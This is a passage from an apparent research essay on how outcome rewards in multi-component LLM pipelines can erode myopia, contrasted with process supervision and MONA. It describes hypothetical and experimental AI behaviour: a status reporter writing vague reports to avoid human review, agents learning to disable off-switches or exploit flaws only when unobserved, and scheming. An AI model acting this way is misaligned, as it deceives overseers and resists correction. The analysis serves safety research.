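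Suppose that evidence is either weak or strong, and that the summarizer describes it with "suggests" or "shows". Let $a$ be the probability that the summarizer follows ordinary usage, with "suggests" for weak evidence and "shows" for strong, instead of the reverse. Let $b$ be the probability that the answerer reads the two words in the ordinary way. The answer is right when their usages match, so the success rate and its derivatives are

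$$S = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = 2b - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial b} = 2a - 1$$

If $a$ and $b$ both start above one half, joint training raises them until both components always follow ordinary usage. If both start below one half, training lowers them until "suggests" always means strong evidence. The success rate reaches 1 either way, so the outcome reward doesn't favour ordinary English.

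Pretrained language models start with $a$ and $b$ close to 1 for words with settled meanings, which protects those words. There is less protection where ordinary usage leaves a choice open, such as between two synonyms or in the order of two facts. In those cases both probabilities may start near one half, and a small chance imbalance can grow into a convention that outsiders do not know, even if no component is hiding anything.

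Freezing the answerer fixes $b$. The summarizer can then adapt to the answerer's existing behavior, including its oddities, but the two cannot develop a new convention together. When one model plays both roles, a single update can change both how it writes summaries and how it reads them.

MMOA-RAG includes a partial safeguard against drift. For each module, the reward at the end of its output is

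$$R_{\text{shared}} + P_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid o)}$$

Here $R_{\text{shared}}$ is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect answer, $P_i$ is the local penalty, and the last term compares the current probability of output $y$, given input $o$, with its probability after imitation training. The setting $\beta$ ranges from 0.2 down to 0.06. If an output has become ten times as probable, the last term subtracts 0.46 at the highest setting and 0.14 at the lowest. If it has become twice as probable, the term subtracts 0.14 or 0.04. The term therefore discourages strange new wordings more than a gradual shift between familiar ones.

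The pipeline's design also limits drift. The selector can output only document numbers, and the rewriter writes for a frozen retriever that cannot learn a private code. Both sub-questions in the Vermont example are still plain English. But Chen and colleagues evaluated the answers and did not check whether the intermediate messages had kept their meaning, so their scores do not measure drift.

### When preparation is harmless

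Joint training is meant to produce a summarizer that includes what the answerer needs. The passages may contain fifty facts, and a grader that checks only accuracy gives no guidance on which two to keep. The summarizer can reasonably choose them based on what the answerer will do with them. Other examples of this kind of help are the instruction GEPA wrote for its first summarizer, to include names and dates useful for follow-up searches, and the extra sub-question about the conference.

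A component's help to later ones becomes a problem when it depends on something that the local score was meant to exclude. A faithfulness score is meant to stop a summary from misrepresenting the passages, but the slanted summary of the five medical trials raises the success rate by misrepresenting them. GEPA's instruction to fill gaps from background knowledge is also suspect, unless the summary marks what came from outside the passages. Later experiments with MONA cover similar cases, in which a model writes easy tests for its own code or passes on information that should not affect a loan decision.

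A score does not always penalize what it was meant to exclude. A grader that overlooks the two missing trials cannot tell the slanted summary from one with well-chosen facts. Builders therefore need to decide what each score is supposed to protect before they can judge the help that components learn to give later ones in joint training. The same private wording might be acceptable in a message that nobody needs to inspect, but not where people must be able to check the evidence passed between components.

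A component that prepares the ground for later ones is not myopic as defined here, even if the preparation is harmless. Builders may welcome the better answers, but they can no longer assume that the component is indifferent to later steps when they argue that it has no reason to resist correction.

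## From preparation to resisting correction: the argument and its objections

A component that prepares the ground for later ones is still a long way from resisting correction. The following argument connects the two, with its conclusion as the sixth premise:

1. The outcome reward reaches the component.
2. Some of the component's possible outputs raise that reward without raising its local score.
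3. Training makes those outputs more common.
4. What the component learns extends to new situations as a tendency to serve later results.
5. Correcting, pausing or replacing a component sometimes lowers those results.
6. The component therefore acquires some tendency to make correction less likely.

Working systems provide direct evidence for the first three premises. Experiments with small simulated agents support the fifth, and some of those agents also learned to avoid interruption. For components built from language models, the fourth and sixth premises rest almost entirely on reasoning.

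### A status reporter

Suppose a pipeline moves a company's customer records to a new database. A worker moves them in stages and keeps a log, and a status reporter summarizes the log after each stage. Any report that mentions a fault goes to a human reviewer, who can pause or cancel the run. The outcome reward is 1 if the move finishes on time and 0 otherwise.

In one stage, 37 records fail a check. The reporter can write "37 records failed a check", which triggers a review, or "Stage complete, nearly all records passed", which does not. In this example, the run has a 50 percent chance of finishing on time after the plain report and a 90 percent chance after the vague one. Both reports are true, so a lenient grader that only compares each statement with the log gives both a local score of 1.0. A strict grader that also checks for omissions gives the vague report 0.7.

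The first premise depends on the system's design. Builders can check whether the outcome reward enters the reporter's training, although they may overlook indirect routes such as prompt revision. The second premise holds here under the lenient grader, and there are plausible cases in real pipelines, such as the extra sub-question about the Vermont team's conference. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to write easy tests that its own later code could pass, which also supports the third premise.

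### How clearly a shared reward distinguishes two reports

With on-time rates of 50 and 90 percent, about nine runs with each report, or 18 in total, are enough for the gap to reach twice its standard error. But if only one run in a hundred contains a fault, it takes about 1,800 runs to collect 18 that do.

Failures in other components can weaken the signal much further. Suppose the rest of the pipeline does its job in only one run in five. The on-time rates then fall to 10 and 18 percent, and the same test needs about 150 runs with each report, or some 30,000 in all, which is more than the 24,000 the policy-gradient method had in the GEPA experiments. As the other components improve, the difference between the two reports becomes easier to detect. The reporter could therefore start to under-report late in training, after builders had tested it and found nothing wrong.

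Shared rewards cause other problems too. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, using a single baseline for agents whose typical rewards differ can make their gradients unstable, so one method normalizes each agent's results separately. Counterfactual credit should reduce the noise, but *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) treats it as an empirical question whether baselines that account for other agents' outputs reduce it in practice.

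A weak signal can also produce what *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents, which contribute little and rely on the others. A lazy status reporter might write "no change" after every stage. It would trigger few reviews, but that would not show that training had taught it to avoid reviews.

The third premise is therefore convincing when an output often makes a large difference to the final result. It is much weaker for rare events, such as most serious faults.

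### Habits or models of consequences

A reporter that has learned to avoid the word "failed" already makes one kind of correction less likely. According to the fourth premise, it would also find ways to keep a run on schedule in situations it never met in training. Researchers disagree about whether selection by results produces anything so general.

On one view, training produces only habits. It strengthens the outputs that came before good results, which leaves many rules of the form "when the log looks like this, write that". These rules need not represent reviewers or deadlines. If the company changed the trigger from "failed" to "incomplete", this reporter would still avoid "failed" and would write "incomplete" as freely as before.

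The reply is that selection favours components that model consequences, because they could adapt to the new trigger without first losing some runs. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers use such quick adaptation to test whether an animal or program is using a model of its surroundings. If it changes its behaviour after a single new piece of information, without relearning each step, it probably is.

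Defenders of the habit view answer that planning works better than habit only under demanding conditions. The component's predictions must be accurate enough that the plan it rates highest is good, and nothing around it can be exploiting its prediction errors. No simpler rule can work as well for the same amount of computation. Even in Go, where the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden, opponents have found positions that strong programs badly misjudge.

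The other side thinks these conditions are easier to meet than they sound. An animal choosing between the left and right arms of a maze has only two simple options, so it has no extravagant plan to overrate. Errors in habits can be exploited too, and the strongest Go programs combine learned judgments with explicit search.

The status reporter's situation is closer to the maze. It has few options, and a language model has already learned in pretraining that reviews take time, so it would only have to learn to use that knowledge. The habit view is therefore less reassuring for language models than for small networks trained from scratch. But a simple rule such as "leave out small faults" might earn just as much reward, in which case training would not favor the planner.

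Both sides also leave out imitation of people who plan, which Farquhar and colleagues mention. A reporter might copy how an anxious project manager words bad news, and this habit could carry over to new situations much as planning would. No one seems to have published a test of whether a jointly trained language-model component extends what it has learned in this way to avoiding correction.

### What an interruption costs

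The fifth premise depends on whether interruptions happened in training and how they affected the agent's reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) shows this with a simulated agent that earns reward by staying in a blue cell, while an operator can use a button to move it away. If the operator uses the button during training, the agent learns to leave the cell, disable the button and come back. If nobody uses the button during training, leaving to disable it only reduces the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to do it. The paper proposes letting the agent perceive itself as still in the cell while the operator moves it, so that the interruption doesn't reduce the reward it perceives.

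The usual goal for such agents is what *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls safe interruptibility, meaning the agent neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that whether an agent has this property depends partly on its learning algorithm. The paper studied cases in which a supervisor replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent's best next action will be carried out, so it ignores the replacement. Evolution strategies take the replacement into account because they compare whole policies by the reward they earn. In a small off-switch task, Q-learning left the switch alone, while evolution strategies learned to disable it.

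In another of their tests, which involved deception, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it can work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. In all 100 training runs with evolution strategies, the agent learned to work properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. In all 100 runs with Q-learning, it learned to try exploiting the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt considered the Q-learning result arguably preferable because it makes the flawed reward obvious.

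An outer loop that compares versions of a pipeline by their final results works much like evolution strategies. Policy gradients, which Langlois and Everitt did not test, also optimize the reward that runs actually earn, so they would probably learn to avoid the interruption too in a case like the off switch.

Q-learning's indifference would probably not protect the status reporter either. In the off-switch task, the supervisor replaces the agent's action, whereas in the pipeline the report goes out as written and the review follows as an event in the reporter's environment. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning does take an intervention into account when the designer treats it as part of the environment.

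Having several learners adds another difficulty, because one can learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, although it loses some reward by doing so. Bob's car learns this without ever being interrupted itself. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not solve the problem.

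One proposal for learners that observe only their own actions is to detect interruptions and remove the affected observations from training. This has been proved to work for agents that keep an estimate of each action's value. The method would backfire in filtered fine-tuning. If builders removed every run that a human had reviewed, only runs with vague reports would remain, and the reporter would learn to imitate those reports.

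The fifth premise also covers less than it may appear to. An outcome reward is given for the whole run, whichever components took part in it. If an equally good reporter replaces the first one halfway through and the move still finishes on time, the reward is the same. Joint training therefore gives a component no general reason to preserve itself, and if reviews improve the final result, training may even favour reports that invite them. Replacing a reporter that has co-adapted with this particular worker would harm the result more, though.

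There is a further gap between the fifth premise and the sixth. A component can learn to make correction less likely only if its outputs affect whether correction happens, and only if they did so often enough in training to influence the reward. A status reporter has a great deal of this influence, as would any component that writes logs, raises alarms or requests permission, but a summarizer whose text no supervisor reads may have none. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions, so small agents can acquire the tendency that the sixth premise describes. It is still unclear how readily components of language-model pipelines acquire it, and how far it spreads beyond the situations in which they learned it.

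### Agents built from trained parts

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a more extreme form of resistance in single models. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He puts the probability of substantial scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on diverse long tasks.

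A schemer in this sense cares about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith defines the relevant episode as the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, this span cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happens after training can affect the gradients. The span can be much shorter, and developers may use the word "episode" to mean something else.

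Carlsmith expected that developers who want an AI to pursue year-long goals would find it impractical to train it over many year-long runs. They might instead assemble an agent from trained parts, without optimizing the whole directly for the goals that users give it. Such an agent falls outside his narrow sense of scheming. It could still behave like a schemer if it had a harmful goal and realized that people would interfere once they noticed. He added that his framework applies if developers train the agent end to end.

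Joint training brings a composite system back within that framework and lengthens each component's episode. A status reporter's episode ends with its report if it is trained on a local score, but lasts until the deadline, perhaps weeks later, if it is trained on whether the move finishes on time. A pause or replacement during the run then falls within the episode. Carlsmith notes that a model that cares only about the current episode may still hide its aims if people would otherwise shut it down before the episode ends. This behavior resembles scheming more closely as the episode gets longer.

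The six-premise argument gives much better reason to expect the reporter to resist a pause than to resist retraining after the run, because the reporter loses no reward for a finished run by ignoring the next one. Selection across many runs could still extend the reporter's horizon, as the experiments with population-based training suggest. Carlsmith also suspects that long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because models become used to reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition, and points out that training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future.

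The noise in a shared reward also affects what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far a model can fall short of the reward it could earn without training correcting it. A reporter whose rare, honest warnings slightly reduce the team's reward may survive training because of this slack. Carlsmith thinks it would be wishful to count on slack for good behaviour, since it allows more departures from the reward of every kind, including bad ones.

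### Which reward paths teach under-reporting

The table shows the gradients for the status reporter under different training designs. The reporter starts out equally likely to write either report. The gradients use the same formula as the medical-summary example and count the outcome reward in full where a design includes it. A positive gradient means training moves the reporter towards the vague report.

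| What shapes the reporter | Effect |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward plus a lenient grader | +0.100 |
| Outcome reward plus a strict grader | +0.025 |
| Outcome reward plus a strict grader, with the clock stopped during reviews | −0.075 |
| Strict grader alone | −0.075 |
| Lenient grader alone | 0 |
| Imitation of runs that finished on time | Vague reports rise from 50 to 64 percent in one round and to 95 percent in five |
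| A developer's choice between two finished reporters, by on-time rate | The developer almost certainly picks the vague one after a few hundred runs |

With the strict grader, the incentive to under-report disappears once the outcome counts for less than three-quarters as much as the local score. Stopping the clock works only if delay is the only way a review reduces reward. If reviewers sometimes cancel runs and a cancelled run scores 0, plain reports again receive less reward on average.

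Changing what the outcome reward measures could also reverse the incentive. Suppose the reward required the records to be correct as well as on time, and reviewers fixed every fault they saw. A plain report would still succeed half the time. A vague one would succeed less than half the time if unreviewed faults spoiled more than about 44 percent of the results, because 90 percent of the remaining 56 percent is about 50 percent. Training would then favour plain reports for serious faults and vague ones for minor faults, which might be close to what the company wants.

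A prompt optimizer could reach the same result as a gradient by reading the records of late runs and adding "mention only faults that stop the work" to the reporter's prompt. If the same model did the work and wrote the reports, training the worker on the outcome could have a similar effect, even if only a strict grader scored the reports.

A strict local score can bring the incentive back if the grader considers the schedule. A judge who predicts which report will help the run finish on time may rate the vague one higher. The reporter would then learn to avoid reviews even though it never received an outcome reward. This is a small-scale case of Ngo's objection to myopic training.

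Keeping the reporter honest may also move the problem to the worker. If only the worker learns from the outcome reward, it can learn to record the 37 failures as "37 records queued for a later check". The reporter then passes on the log's contents, the strict grader finds no omission, and no review happens. Like Bob's car, the worker has adapted to an interruption that another component would have triggered.

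## Supervising steps or supervising results

The strict grader kept the status reporter honest because it judged the report itself and ignored the deadline. Process-based training uses judgments of the steps, while outcome-based training uses the final result. If every component of a pipeline learns only from judgments of its own step, outcome rewards seem not to reach any of them, though this depends on where the judgments come from.

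### Factored cognition

People can judge the steps of a long task separately only if each step makes sense on its own. Factored cognition means splitting a long task into short subtasks of this kind, then collecting demonstrations or feedback for each. Dividing a task is itself a subtask, so a system can learn to do it too. Ought (2022), a research organization that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*.

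Ought used the example of a literature review for someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. A pipeline for this review could have four components. A clarifier establishes which supplements and benefits the person has in mind. A searcher lists candidate papers. A screener checks whether each study covers a similar question and population, is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis, and has an acceptable risk of bias. A synthesizer combines the studies that pass. If none pass, the pipeline relaxes the question and searches again.

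Under process-based training, raters read a study and mark the screener's verdict right or wrong. They have to understand clinical trials, but they don't need to know what the final answer will be. Only their ratings change the screener's weights. Other raters compare search terms, or check the synthesis against the studies that passed screening.

Under outcome-based training, users rate the final answer and all four components learn from that rating. In a hypothetical case, users rate a clear yes 9 out of 10 on average, but rate a finding of insufficient evidence only 6. Passing three small, badly run trials makes a clear answer more likely, so training makes the screener more lenient. The screener still writes "low risk of bias", but the phrase now partly means that including the study will please the user, so anyone who reads the screening record to check the answer will be misled.

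Process-based training still involves some foresight, because a person who rates search terms has to imagine which papers they would find. But the rating does not depend on what the later components do with those papers. If the screener favours papers with long abstracts, training does not reward the searcher for supplying them unless the rater knows about this quirk and approves of exploiting it.

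### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought thinks most systems fall between process-based and outcome-based training. At the process-based end, a question-answering system has separate networks that write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and shorten long answers, and each learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task. At the outcome-based end, one network maps questions to answers, perhaps with a jointly optimized retriever. A system in the middle might keep the separate networks but learn its query strategies from ratings of the final answers. Ought also puts Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services in the middle, because each service has a clear role but learns from its own outcomes.

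A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without being given their rules, has three networks. One turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how an action changes that state, and a third estimates the state's value and suggests the next move. Training optimizes all three together, for high reward and for consistency with one another. The internal state therefore need not correspond to anything a person would recognize on the board, even though the second network looks like a model of the game.

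Ought gave two reasons to supervise process rather than outcomes. First, for many important tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. Second, where outcomes are available, a sufficiently capable system will eventually find ways to improve the measured outcome without improving the actual one.

Uesato and colleagues gave a version of the second argument that bears directly on myopia. An assistant that learns from users' total satisfaction may gradually steer those users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, but training does not select for such steering if users rate each action separately.

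Builders are nevertheless tempted to train on the result. According to Ought, end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one metric, but it changes what the parts mean until nobody can interpret them in isolation. The claim about improvement is easy to accept, because joint training can start from separately trained components and then only has to find some change that raises the score, as it did in MMOA-RAG.

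The second half is less certain. A final score doesn't reward a component for keeping to its role, but other parts of the training can. In Mao and colleagues' memory system, adding a share of the outcome to the local rewards even improved the agents' local work. Ought's warning applies best when the final score is the only training signal.

### Whether either regime sustains itself

Ought called both regimes attractors, meaning that a system built one way tends to stay that way. An outcome-based system stays outcome-based because its parts no longer have separate meanings, which leaves little for a rater to judge. A process-based system might stay process-based because of its own procedures. For example, if one component proposed changing some weights to improve overall results, another could review the proposal and reject it because the affected component would no longer have a role that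 makes sense apart from the global objective.

Ought admitted that this second attractor looks much weaker. It works only within individual systems and depends on a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and those without one. Supervising outcomes also had a better track record. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones, which nobody knew how to make competitive on standard benchmarks.

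Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, asked why the people who maintain a system would add a rule protecting each component's separate role. He agreed that the rule would work, but said that in any real deployment the maintainers would face strong pressure to optimize end to end for the outcome. He also thought people's limited time for supervision might be better spent specifying the outcome well than specifying complicated processes.

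His objection is hard to answer using Ought's argument alone, because the reviewing component protects the process only if someone has already chosen to protect it. Vendrov suggested a possible economic reason to do so. A robotic arm can combine a general vision network with a general action network, and the makers of each can spread its training cost over many products. A component that many pipelines share has to keep a meaning that all of them can use. But Vendrov noted that builders often fine-tune general models for one application, and he was unsure whether the result has the safety profile of a process-based or an outcome-based system. Fine-tuning a component on one pipeline's final score again rewards it for that pipeline's outcome.

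### Grade-school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions. Each line of a solution counted as a step.

For the process-based version, the model learned to imitate the worked solutions. For the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, with five worked examples in its prompt, and learned to imitate those that ended with the right number. This is the filtered fine-tuning described earlier, applied to reasoning.

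The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured trace error, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained at least one wrong step, by having people read 200 such solutions from each model. In the table, an outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and was trained on human labels. Each system wrote 96 solutions per test problem and used the method in the second column to choose one.

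| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Right final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Right final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Five examples, then an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
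| Worked solutions, then a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |
| Worked solutions, then an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Training on final answers alone gave almost as many right answers as training on worked solutions, and needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But more of the right answers it produced came with wrong reasoning. One solution to a problem about face masks included the line "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

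The trace error rates are rough because two raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if it counted only the errors both raters marked, and 31.7 percent if it counted every error either marked. For the model that imitated worked solutions, the corresponding range is 4.8 to 18.0 percent.

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that a model trained with an outcome reward model made no more reasoning errors than one trained on human judgments of the steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent. The reward model probably learned to recognize sound steps because that was easier than working out the answer itself. They warned that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom helps to reach the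 right answer. In other fields, undesirable behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulation can raise reported satisfaction.

The version that learned from a process reward model came closest to myopic training in this experiment, because each step was its own episode. The language model wrote 96 candidates for the next line, the reward model picked the best, and the language model later learned to imitate the picks. Its final-answer error of 12.9 percent was practically the same as the best result, so the short episodes barely affected accuracy here.

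Even this version depended partly on results. The human raters marked a step as a major mistake if it was false or if it made the correct solution unreachable without undoing it, which is partly a judgment about later steps. The process reward model had only 1,560 labelled solutions to learn from, so the researchers started it from the weights of the outcome reward model. They also ran five rounds of training and kept the round with the lowest final-answer error.

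### Harder mathematics

Six months later, OpenAI repeated the comparison with far more human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The paper used MATH, a set of competition-style problems much harder than GSM8K. Human labellers marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

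The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model based on GPT-4. They trained an outcome reward model on roughly ten times as many solutions, with the final answers checked automatically. A fixed GPT-4 model wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model chose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time. It clearly beat the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the models could not have seen in training, it scored 72.9 percent, against 63.8 for the outcome reward model and 61.3 for majority voting.

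The two large models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled test at a smaller scale. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of label. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. According to Lightman and colleagues, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision performs better once there is more of it. This may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers.

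The performance that a safer method gives up is called its alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative tax, because it was safer and performed better. If that held generally, builders would have no reason to train on results, and Vendrov's objection would no longer apply. But the researchers trained only the graders and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions against them. Their finding therefore applies to choosing among finished solutions, and leaves open what happens when a component trains against its grader for a long time.

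The step labels also reflected information about results. The labellers could see the correct final answer, which helped them resolve their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution. Most of the solutions they labelled had wrong final answers but high ratings from the current reward model. Choosing such solutions is a sensible use of the labellers' time in mathematics. In the iron review, a rater who knew which conclusion was expected might judge a study's risk of bias differently.

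### Summarizing books one section at a time

OpenAI had already applied factored cognition to a whole pipeline in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). The researchers divided each novel into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarized each section, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book. Each task also included the summaries of preceding parts for context.

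People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries the model had written. They judged each summary only against its immediate input, which might be a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries. In reinforcement learning, each summary was likewise its own episode, and no reward passed from one summary to another. If a section summary left something out and this made the chapter summary worse, the section summary's reward did not fall.

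Dividing the task made supervision affordable. Otherwise, someone would have to read the whole book to write or judge a single summary, which the researchers estimated would cost over 50 times as much per example. The division also let a person trace a doubtful statement in the final summary back to the original text.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15 percent received a 5, but their average rating was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

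Some of these mistakes show what a component loses when it receives nothing from later steps. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The surrounding chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a detail that matters at the end may look too trivial to include in the summary of an early section. Rewarding the model for the final summary could in principle have taught it which kinds of small detail tend to matter later, a harmless form of preparation.

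Wu and colleagues never passed the reward for a final summary down to the summaries it was built from, so it is unknown whether such a reward would have helped in practice. Their results with the higher levels of the tree were discouraging even without passing rewards between levels. A model trained only on the first group of sections and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before. They left open whether longer episodes would be better. These would give the model more realistic inputs, but would cover fewer books for the same computation and require the reward model to score less familiar text.

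More training on the lowest level usually improved the summaries one level up. The lower-level summaries helped just by being better summaries, as the model was not rewarded for helping the level above. The levels were not fully isolated, however, because a single model wrote the summaries at all of them. Rewarding it for combining summaries also changed how it wrote the ones it would later combine.

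### Step labels that carry the result

Human step labels are expensive, and in 2023 researchers found a way to do without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they have another language model, the completer, finish the solution $N$ times from that step. If $a_j$ is the answer of the $j$-th continuation and $a^*$ the correct answer, the step's score is

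$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose the method is applied to the literature review, and the screener passes a badly run trial that a careful reader would reject. The synthesizer then finishes the review eight times, and six answers match the reference, so passing the trial scores 6/8, or 0.75. If the screener rejects the trial, only three answers match, so rejecting it scores 3/8, or 0.375. Neither score depends on a reader's opinion of the trial. A screener that learns from these scores will pass the trial, even though each score arrives immediately and applies to a single step.

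Like Optimas's local rewards, this score reflects the expected final reward, so the horizon extends to the end of the run. The estimate is noisy because it uses only eight continuations, which give a score of 0.75 a standard error of about 0.15.

Math-Shepherd's reward model learned from a cruder label, chosen mainly because it was convenient for a language model to predict. A step counted as good if at least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Under this rule both of the screener's choices get a 1, so the label hardly favours passing the bad trial. But it also counts many faulty steps as good. If only 5 percent of continuations from a faulty step succeed, the step still has a 34 percent chance of counting as good with eight continuations ($1 - 0.95^8$), and a 19 percent chance with four. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' check of 160 steps they labelled by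 hand, where the crude labels agreed with theirs 86 percent of the time with four continuations and less often with more.

The scores depend on the completer as well as on the step. A strong completer may repair a mistake that a weak one would carry through to the end, so the same step can get different labels from different completers. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels, and that labels were much worse when the completer had not trained on the questions it was completing. This suggests checking any step-level reward in a pipeline by replacing a later component and rescoring the same outputs from an earlier one. If the scores change, they depend partly on the later component.

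Reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. With an ordinary outcome reward model, accuracy reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent. Math-Shepherd was also better than a reward model trained on PRM800K at choosing among solutions to MATH problems. But Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times larger and came from models more like the ones being tested, so this result does not show that computed labels are better than human ones.

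Later datasets used the idea on a larger scale. *VisualPRM* (2025) covers problems that include images and scores about 2 million steps, with 16 continuations each. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes versions of the idea that use tree search, which explores many branching continuations, as the most effective recent way to produce step labels. Both papers describe their work as process supervision, a term Ought had used for the alternative to optimizing results.

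### Practice in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's R1, the most influential reasoning model of early 2025, was trained without step rewards. The Chinese company, where some of the Math-Shepherd researchers worked, had tried process reward models for R1, but its January 2025 report lists them among the unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, a model that trains against a learned grader finds ways to raise its score without reasoning better, so developers have to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for choosing among finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

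DeepSeek instead rewarded the reasoning mainly for correct final answers, which could be checked with simple rules, and for following a required format. An early version trained this way mixed languages in its reasoning. To make the text readable, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

DeepSeek's reasons apply unevenly to composite systems. A pipeline already has natural steps, because each component's output is one. Judging those steps is still difficult, and the GPT-4o judge performed near chance on Optimas's pipelines. The problem with graders also applies to composite systems. After reinforcement learning had improved Mistral-7B, using Math-Shepherd's reward model to choose among its solutions to MATH problems gave 41.1 percent accuracy, compared with 42.3 percent for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues thought the original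 reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

Research on step-level rewards has continued, including for agents, whose steps are searches, tool calls and messages. Many of these rewards, including C3's credit for messages and the Teacher's ratings in Sun and colleagues' system, still derive from final results. Builders who use such methods don't have to define what makes a good search or message. But knowing that a system has step-level rewards is not enough to tell whether those rewards are local.

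One recent method avoids both human raters and continuations. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader of ordinary written proofs on step labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check whether each step of a proof is valid. Each label is independent of how the rest of the proof uses the step. No such checker exists for a screener's judgment of a clinical trial, so builders have to pay people who understand trials, trust a model's judgment, or compute the labels from results, which reopens the reward path.

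## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

Scoring each step separately does not by itself make training myopic. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told AXRP that people who train reasoning models with step-level rewards typically still optimize the sum of those rewards. An early step then gets credit for every later score it raises. Farquhar and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Lindner and Rohin Shah, developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which removes that credit. It rewards each step with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be and ignores later rewards.

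### The two objectives

At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximizes

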